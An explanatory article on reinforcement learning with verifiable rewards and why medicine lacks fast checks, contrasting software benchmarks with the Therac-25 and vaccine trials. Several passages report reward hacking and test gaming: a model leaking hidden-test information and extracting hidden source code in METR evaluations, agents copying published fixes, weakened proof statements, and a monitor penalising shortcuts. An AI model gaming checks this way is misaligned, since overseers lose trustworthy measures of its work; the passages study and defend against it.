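# Training AI on verifiable feedback where no fast automatic check exists: the case of medicine

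## What does training on automatic checks require of a task?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains an AI model by having a program check each of the model's attempts at a task and using the result as the reward. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this method. Checking takes little time or computation in both fields, because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run a piece of code and check the output.

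Medicine has few fast automatic checks. The result that matters is the clinical outcome, meaning what happens to a patient, such as survival, infection, side effects or quality of life. Clinical outcomes can take years to appear and depend heavily on chance, so two patients with the same disease and treatment may fare quite differently. No one may search for the best treatment by trying every option on people, either. Developers of medical AI therefore train on substitutes (exam answers, doctors' written criteria, patient records, simulations, laboratory results), and a substitute's value depends on how much of the original training method still works with it.

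### The training loop

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates every part of the training loop with a small task, adding up the prime numbers below 20. The policy (the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing what to say or do) answers the question several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier, the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded, extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more likely. The loop moves on to other tasks and later returns to the same ones.

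The check covers only the final number, so the reasoning before it can take any form, and nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known results. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. Any function that returns the right values passes, however it works, so the method also suits tasks with many correct solutions.

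In the older method, training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction becomes the reward. This suits a request such as "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and helpfulness matter and no answer key exists. But the reward is only as good as the prediction, and the model being trained can learn to score higher without giving better answers.

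*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), although earlier researchers had already trained language models on the correctness of their answers. OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 then made the method a standard part of training across the industry.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a version of the model that learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million checked attempts. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

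### How rewards become an update

A reward of 1 tells the optimizer little by itself, since on an easy question every rollout earns it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, therefore scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. The score is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The optimizer makes the two passes more likely, with a weight of 1.73 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.58 each. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative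 Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a pass equals the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, here √(6 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.73.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
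| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are the important ones because in both cases the model learns nothing from the task. The mean is 0 if all eight rollouts fail and 1 if all eight pass. Either way, every reward equals the mean, so the task does not change the model's parameters. (Strictly, the formula then gives 0 ÷ 0, which trainers treat as zero.)

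In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call a group silent when its rollouts all pass or all fail. They prove that the update from a mixed group equals its standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between its average pass and its average failure. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when half the rollouts fail.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails produce no update, and they are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, all eight rollouts agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a task the policy solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With eight rollouts per group, 44% of the problems would produce no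 update. With 64 rollouts, 17% still would not, and about 11% would produce none at any group size because the model had solved them either every time or never. With a stronger model, fewer problems would be impossible and more would be trivial.

In any new field, a model has to succeed sometimes before this training can help it succeed more often. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of tasks on which every rollout failed. The correlation doesn't establish the direction of cause, since a weaker model also fails more.

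One way to get a training signal from a task the model never solves is to give it the opening part of a known solution and let it finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) made a substantial fraction of the unsolved problems in its training set learnable this way. The method works only where someone already has a solution.

### The verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the general pattern into a rule of thumb, the "verifier's law", in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

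1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many attempts can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Checks must be fast and run at scale because training involves so many attempts. Checking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts one after another, at three seconds each, would have taken about six months. Checks can be too slow even in computing. Guo and colleagues write that they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning in software engineering because evaluation was slow, and that R1 improved little over its predecessor there.

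GRPO makes noise in the check more damaging because it gives rare successes extra weight. In the table above, a lone pass among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest positive score in the table. If the check passed that answer by mistake, the mistake gets more weight than any one of several correct passes would. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a related loss in a simulation. When a checker whose scores correlated 0.5 with true quality chose among 4,096 candidates, it delivered 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would have. The simulation involved only selection among finished answers, not training, and it assumed that the checker's errors were random, which is less harmful than errors a policy can learn to exploit.

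The graded reward is the condition that tasks most often lack, and Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack it too. His remedy is to average pass/fail results over many examples. A richer check can also help on a single problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deals with programs that must come with a mathematical proof of their own correctness. Nearly every early attempt fails, and a bare "fail" treats a proof that is one step short the same as a program that does not even compile. The remedy there was to compute the reward from the proof checker's detailed error messages, so that near misses earned more. (Medical developers pursue something similar with rubrics, lists of weighted written criteria.)

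Wei's most useful point for medicine may be that people can partly create verifiability. An answer to a competition problem is hard to check from scratch but trivial to check with an answer key. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, a machine can judge any number of submissions. In both cases, a person does the slow work once and every later check is quick. A radiologist who labels a collection of scans does the same for medical images. But no one can prepare an answer key for a treatment that nobody has tried. Wei's example of something easier to propose than to verify is a new diet. Anyone can suggest living on bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether a population does well on it.

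Wei describes ease of training as "proportional" to verifiability, but he gives no unit for measuring either. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these were easy to verify. He adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample was partly selected for those properties. Still, the mechanism is sound, and Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from practice. They credit their results to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and they name tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

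### Two more conditions, visible from medicine

In mathematics and programming, two further requirements hold so easily that it is natural to leave them off the list.

Failed attempts must be harmless, because GRPO cannot learn without them. A group of attempts that all succeed gives no training signal, and the standard deviation of the rewards peaks when half the group fails. Trainers therefore look for tasks that the policy often gets wrong. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to answer questions about medical images, gave priority to questions that the policy answered correctly in three to five of eight tries. The three to five wrong answers to each of these questions used some electricity but harmed no one. If each rollout were a treatment given to a person, the same schedule would require deliberately harming or failing about half the patients throughout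 training.

The check must also measure the result that people want. Most rewards are proxies, meaning quantities that trainers measure in place of that result. This condition is separate from low noise, because random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, while a mismatch between the proxy and the goal remains. Training tends to widen the mismatch, because the optimizer favours whatever raises the reward, whether or not it serves the goal. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without the achievement that the reward was meant to measure. In the proof-writing task above, a policy can do this by weakening the statement it has to prove until the statement is trivially true, and the proof checker will correctly accept the proof.

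*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an analysis of AI programming agents, describes how written requirements can differ from what people want, and how the model of the environment used for testing can differ from the real one. Both problems can also arise in medicine. A developer might reward tumour shrinkage when patients want longer lives, or reward longer lives in a simulated patient whose body does not respond as real ones do.

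*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the developers of the Qwen language models, argues that every verifier is a proxy for human intent and that sustained training against an imperfect one makes reward hacking inevitable. It is concerned with programming, where even a careful set of tests can pass a faulty program. The claim looks too strong for summing prime numbers, because the right number is the entire task and a check on it measures almost exactly what is wanted. Lambert considers models fairly robust to reward hacking in mathematics and code. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the desired result the check captures, which varies enormously from task to task.

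Medical exam questions can satisfy nearly all the other conditions and still fail this one. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 21,529 examples, most of them questions about medical images and 2,000 of them text questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Nine tenths of the reward came from matching the stored answer and one tenth from using the required format. The checks were fast, objective and harmless, and training raised mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.80% to 66.73%. The gain is evidence that the model got better at answering such questions, but not that patients would do better if doctors acted on its answers, because neither the reward nor the benchmarks included clinical outcomes.

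## Why does repeated trial and checking work for software?

Repairing a program comes close to meeting every condition for training on automatic checks. One example is a bug in SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra. Its function nthroot_mod is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When p divides a exactly, x = 0 is always a solution, but someone reported that the function did not return it. SymPy's developers wrote a fix and tests for it, and both went into the project's public history.

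### From bug report to reward

A record like this is enough to build a task. The nthroot_mod bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures how well models repair real programs, and developers build training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen team's method, in which an automated pipeline takes a pull request (a set of changes that a developer submits to a project) and separates the fix from the tests. The pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix and puts that copy in a sandbox, where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside. It also checks that the tests fail on the faulty program and pass once the human fix is in place.

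The model receives the bug report and the faulty program. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it decides that it has finished, and its edits form the patch. The tests run only after that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model never sees the tests and that they come in two sets. The first set fails on the original program and should pass after a correct repair. The second set passes on the original program and must still pass after the repair. A patch that made nthroot_mod return 0 for every input would find the missing root but fail the second set.

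In training, a patch that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other patch gets 0. The model makes several attempts at the same bug, each in its own sandbox, and GRPO compares their rewards as it does for mathematics problems.

### What a million attempts cost

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, timed scripted attempts of 150 actions each on four kinds of sandbox. Running the environment took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds per attempt. A million attempts would therefore need between 6,495 and 11,811 hours of sandbox time, which a thousand sandboxes working side by side would get through in half a day or less. The model's own computation and the scoring come on top. (The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, but the slow options in their comparison were affordable too.)

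Running so many copies at once is now routine. *Orchard* (2026), which presents an open-source training framework, reports a stress test in which 1,000 sandboxes started, ran four commands each and shut down within 26 seconds. *CUA-Gym* (2026) used 2,000 virtual machines to train models that operate a computer through its screen. After each attempt, the system reset the machine to a clean snapshot for the next attempt.

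Resetting the program also helps the model learn. Every attempt at the nthroot_mod bug starts from an identical program, so differences in reward come from what the model did. Bad patches have no lasting effect either. If the model deletes half the library, it gets a reward of 0, and the next attempt starts from the original program.

Repeated trial and checking is affordable for software, but it is still expensive. One *CUA-Gym* training run occupied 192 graphics processors for about five days, and most of the cost came from making the attempts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) found that 256 coding environments on a single machine began to compete for its processor and disk. *SWE-World* (2026) calls this kind of training "expensive and brittle" and replaces the running program with a model that predicts what the program would do. That saves machinery but gives up the main attraction of software,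 that the actual program can be run. More money or better engineering reduces all of these problems.

### Tests that reject good repairs and accept bad ones

The developers' pull request for the nthroot_mod task fixed three separate problems with the function, and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two. This is a false negative, a correct answer that the check rejects, and in training it would push the model away from a good repair.

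OpenAI found many more cases when it audited the benchmark in February 2026. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug but gave its function a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention, as with nthroot_mod.

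OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and any faults among the unaudited problems would add to that. Faults should be more common among problems a model keeps failing, because a broken test is one reason it might never pass. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same pattern in training tasks, with a much larger share of faulty tasks among those that no attempt solved. A trainer who mistakes faulty tasks for hard ones and gives them extra attempts wastes those attempts.

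Some models passed the faulty problems anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing such a test reflects memory of the published code at least as much as skill at fixing software.

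OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers reviewing in parallel counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the tasks those models passed must include broken ones amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

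Some broken tasks can be passed with a wrong answer because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Wrong answers that pass are called false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which an automated attacker searched for them. The attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

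### When the score depends on how cheating counts

A model can also pass a check without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

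| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, yet the largest is more than twenty times the smallest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate is especially weak because it is far longer than any task in the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, those tasks take people a day at most.

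METR measured a finished model. The choice of scoring rule would have had a larger effect during training, because the model would have learned from it.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose that a check makes mistakes at random. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and let b be the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct answer fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that

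expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true correctness

True correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × true correctness. A correct answer scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one scores 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

If the share of correct attempts rises from 40% to 60%, the average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.52, so a real gain of 0.20 appears as a gain of 0.14. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant 0.1, so only the factor of 0.7 affects learning. The trainer can compensate by using about twice as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2), which would show the improvement as clearly as a perfect check would.

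The formula also applies when most rewards go to wrong patches. Suppose the model solves a hard bug one time in twenty. Correct patches that pass then make up 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of all attempts, and wrong patches that pass make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so about 70% of the rewarded patches are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because a correct patch has an 80% chance of a reward, compared with 10% for a wrong one. The undeserved rewards are spread across many different wrong patches, so no single mistake is reinforced for long.

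Training improves the model only if 1 − a − b is above zero. At zero, a correct answer is no more likely to pass than a wrong one, as when a coin toss decides every case. Below zero, wrong answers pass more often and the model gets worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. In its experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the boundary was at zero, as predicted.

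Real training runs have a limited budget, though, so a run that learns more slowly may end with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments in which the final score was 20.8 with a clean check. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, the score was 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. Milder noise can make almost no difference. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best average reward of 0.893 on unit tests with 15% false positives and 30% false negatives, against 0.892 with 5% of each. However, each setting had only one random seed, and reporting the best point of each run makes the noisy runs look better than they were.

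If a and b are known, the trainer can undo the distortion on average. Cai and colleagues subtract a from each reward and divide the result by 1 − a − b. In the example, a pass is then worth about 1.29 and a failure about −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The correction has to replace GRPO's usual scoring, which would cancel it out.

### Why models exploit systematic errors

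The formula assumes that a and b do not depend on what the answer contains. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checks break this assumption, for example when a particular phrase makes a false positive more likely. A model can learn to cause such systematic errors.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker was altered to also accept any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with the altered checker answered 0.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound one.

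In such a case, the false-positive rate, a, rises during training. A model that rarely writes "python" on arithmetic problems rarely triggers the fault, so a is close to zero at first and an early audit of the checker might find nothing wrong. But an answer that includes the word always passes, so GRPO makes the word more likely and a increases. Once every answer includes it, every answer passes and the updates stop, so training no longer moves the model back towards doing the arithmetic. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage over honest answers was too small.

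Coding agents have also found shortcuts. In one set of training attempts that *The Verification Horizon* analyses, the model retrieved material from the published solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The patches that passed may well have been correct, since a copied fix does repair the program. But the tests don't show whether the model found the bug itself or looked up the answer, and a new bug has no published fix to copy.

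To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen team used a monitor that read the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer inspected recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. With the monitor, 0.6% of attempts on three benchmarks passed with the help of a shortcut, compared with 28.6% when there was no monitor. The share that passed without a shortcut was 60.5%, compared with 40.2%.

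The Qwen team concludes from results like these that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep changing the verifier along with the model. A list of shortcuts written before training would have missed the ones the model discovered later, which is a good reason to keep updating the monitor. There is some reason to doubt the 0.6% figure, because the same monitor supplied the penalties during training and counted the shortcuts at the end. Any shortcut it missed was counted as legitimate work, and training rewarded the model for finding such shortcuts.

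Developers can use repeated trial and checking because finding a flaw in the check wastes only a few attempts. When they notice that the model has exploited a flaw, they fix the check and run the training again.

### The Therac-25

Software has that advantage in a sandbox but loses it when its failures injure people. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

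The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the machine from operating unsafely. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years. Parts of the program ran at the same time and shared memory without proper coordination, so some faults appeared only when events happened in a particular order at a particular speed. The machine could be used normally for a long time without triggering one. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he said he meant hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy as one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

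People were also slow to recognize the failures. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, immediately told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL wrote back in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused one. A month later it gave the same answer to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, which found no electrical fault and put its machine back into service. Four days after that, the machine overdosed another patient. A software problem came to light only then, ten months after the injury in Marietta. Another patient in Yakima received an overdose the following January.

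A sandboxed test would have reported each failure within seconds, without harming anyone. In the hospitals, each failure injured a patient, and the evidence was so hard to interpret that the manufacturer repeatedly denied the failure. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on a single cause, but they note that the Therac-20 contained related software faults and injured no one because its hardware interlocks stopped the machine. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, the changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

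## Why can a vaccine not be checked like a program?

Developers cannot return a person to their original state after an injection, as they can with a broken program, and no two people start out identical. A vaccine's success is also hard to see in any one person, because most people in a trial would have stayed well without it. Developers therefore have to compare large groups and wait until enough people in them have caught the disease.

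### From design to monitoring

Vaccine developers begin with cheap tests that put nobody at risk, and test the vaccine in people only if the results are good. The times below are typical ranges, and individual vaccines vary widely.

| Stage | Tested on | What it can reveal | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing yet | Which part of the virus to show the immune system | Days to months |
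| Laboratory | Cells | Whether the vaccine produces the intended protein | Weeks to months |
| Animals | Mice, monkeys and others | Immune response, serious toxicity, sometimes protection against deliberate infection | Months to a few years |
| Phase 1 | Tens of volunteers | Common side effects, a tolerable dose, immune response | Months to two years |
| Phase 2 | Hundreds | The best dose, immune response in different groups, less common side effects | Months to two years |
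| Phase 3 | Thousands to tens of thousands | Whether fewer vaccinated people fall ill | One to four years or more |
| Monitoring after approval | Up to millions | Rare harms, how long protection lasts | Years |

Phase 3 is usually the first stage large enough to measure the clinical outcome. Earlier stages mostly measure proxies, and candidates often do well on those and then fail. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the state of medical AI, cites an estimate that about nine in ten drug candidates entering phase 1 never win approval. All of those candidates had looked promising in the laboratory and in animals. Of the failures, 40% to 50% come from a lack of benefit and about 30% from unacceptable toxicity. The estimate covers drugs in general, so the rate for vaccines may differ.

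### The fastest case

The COVID-19 vaccine from the German company BioNTech and the American company Pfizer shows how quickly the whole process can go. It consists of mRNA, genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention had shared the virus's genetic sequence by January 2020, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*. A combined phase 1, 2 and 3 study began on April 29, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*.

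The companies had four mRNA candidates. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* explains that they chose BNT162b2 because it produced neutralizing antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells, with fewer and milder side effects. Neutralizing antibodies are a proxy for protection, and only BNT162b2 went on to the large trial, so nobody knows whether one of the other three would have protected people better.

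The large trial began on July 27. *From Bench to the Clinic* reports that it enrolled 43,548 people aged 16 or over at 152 sites and gave half of them the vaccine and half a placebo, in two doses 21 days apart. Researchers then waited for participants to catch COVID-19 in their ordinary lives. On November 9, BioNTech (2020) reported a first analysis of 94 cases. On November 18, Pfizer (2020) announced the final count of 170, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

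Efficacy is the proportion of illness that the vaccine prevents. The main analysis covered 17,411 vaccinated people and 17,511 on placebo, so

efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 17,411) ÷ (162 ÷ 17,511) ≈ 0.95

This single check took 114 days from the start of the large trial. Counting enough infections would normally have taken longer, according to Science News' *New Pfizer results show its COVID-19 vaccine is nearly 95% effective*, but the virus was spreading rapidly in the United States. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which would take more than 3,200 years at 114 days each.

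The trial also left much unanswered. When regulators first authorized the vaccine, nobody had data beyond two months after vaccination, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). The original trial report, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020), did not address protection in children or pregnant women. A longer comparison would have helped, but one was hard to justify after such a good result. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that people in the placebo group would get the vaccine too, which made a long-term blinded study impossible.

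### How many people one check takes

Suppose that 1% of unvaccinated people catch a disease during a trial and that a new vaccine has an efficacy of 60%, so that 0.4% of vaccinated people catch it. The developers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial detects the benefit. They also want to limit false alarms, so they use the standard 5% threshold for statistical significance. The usual approximation gives

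people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.004 × 0.996) ÷ (0.01 − 0.004)² ≈ 3,000

An arm is one of the groups in the comparison. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the case counts vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference that the trial has to detect. With 3,000 people per arm, the developers would expect about 30 cases on placebo and 12 on the vaccine. Nearly 6,000 people would not fall ill, but the trial has to include them because nobody can tell in advance who will.

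The number of people needed depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 0.1% of unvaccinated people caught it, testing the same vaccine would take about 30,000 people per arm. A more effective vaccine can be tested with fewer people, and the formula gives roughly 900 per arm for 95% efficacy and a 1% infection rate. About 0.9% of the placebo group in the Pfizer-BioNTech analysis fell ill, so a much smaller trial could have shown the benefit, but the larger one collected cases faster and gave more information about safety.

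Suppose a model designs vaccines and learns from trials of its designs. An update that used 1,024 checks, twice as many as one step of R1-Zero's training, would need 1,024 trials of 6,000 people each, or about 6 million people. If half the designs failed, the rate that works best for GRPO, about 1.5 million people would receive a vaccine that did not work. If all the trials ran at the same time and in the same places, they could share one placebo group, which would cut the total to about 3 million people, but the next update would need another 3 million.

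Smaller trials would not solve the problem, even though random errors in a check mostly just slow learning down. Suppose each arm had 300 people, and a design passed whenever the vaccinated group had fewer cases than the placebo group. A vaccine with 60% efficacy would pass about 74% of the time and a useless one about 42%, a gap of 0.32. In the full-size trial, the useful vaccine passes 80% of the time and the useless one 2.5%, a gap of 0.775. Making up for the smaller gap would take about six times as many trials (0.775² ÷ 0.32² ≈ 6). The total would still be about 3.6 million people, and each trial would take just as long.

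### How many people it takes to rule out a harm

Testing safety takes even more people, because the harms that matter most in a vaccine for healthy people can be very rare. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, the chance that it affects none of 30,000 vaccinated people is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if researchers see no cases among 30,000 people, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, if they see no cases among n people, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

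In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 21,720 people received the vaccine, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. A harm that none of them suffered could therefore still affect as many as 1 in 7,200 people. In 2021, monitoring of the wider population linked the vaccine to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The risk was too small and too concentrated in one group for the trial to detect reliably.

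The rule of three also assumes that the harm never occurs without the vaccine. If it does, researchers have to detect an increase, which takes more people. They faced this problem with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea. Infants naturally develop intussusception in some cases, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. In the trials before RotaShield's approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed it, as did one of about 4,600 infants on placebo. Chance could easily have produced a difference that small.

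American regulators approved RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending its use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the extra risk at roughly one case per 10,000 infants. The trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, largely to look for this harm.

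Even once its risk was known, whether RotaShield was a good vaccine depended on who would receive it. Rotavirus killed few children in the United States but hundreds of thousands a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine could have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Anyone designing a pass/fail reward would have to make that judgment before training began.

### Immune measurements as a faster check

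For some diseases, vaccine developers have a quicker check called a correlate of protection. This is an immune measurement, often the level of an antibody in the blood, that predicts whether a vaccinated person will be protected. It is one kind of surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement used in place of a clinical outcome. For hepatitis B, doctors generally treat an antibody level of at least 10 milli-international units per millilitre after vaccination as protective. A developer can measure that level about a month after the last dose, without waiting for anyone to be exposed to the virus.

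A correlate also reduces the number of people a trial needs. In a phase 3 trial, most of the information comes from the few participants who fall ill, while an antibody test measures a level in everyone, so a few hundred people may be enough. When Pfizer and BioNTech sought authorization for children aged 5 to 11 in 2021, their main evidence of benefit was that the children's antibody levels matched those of young adults in whom the vaccine had already prevented illness.

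Those comparisons rest on earlier trials that counted infections. They work best when the new vaccine resembles the old one and the measured antibody itself stops the virus. A different kind of vaccine might raise antibody levels just as much without giving the same protection. A model trained to maximize antibody levels would be rewarded for finding such vaccines just as it would for finding good ones.

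Human researchers have also mistaken an antibody response for protection. In the mid-1960s, American researchers gave infants an inactivated vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies. The infants produced antibodies, which suggested that the vaccine worked. But when the virus spread, the vaccinated infants became much sicker than the others. In one trial, 20 of 31 vaccinated infants caught RSV, and of those 20, 16 needed hospital treatment and two died. In the comparison group, 21 infants caught RSV and one needed hospital treatment.

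The researchers knew of the harm by the end of winter 1966–67, but explaining it took decades. Many of the antibodies attached to the virus without neutralizing it, and the vaccine had also primed a damaging immune reaction in the lungs. The test had measured the quantity of antibodies, but their function mattered more. Regulators did not approve a vaccine against RSV until 2023.

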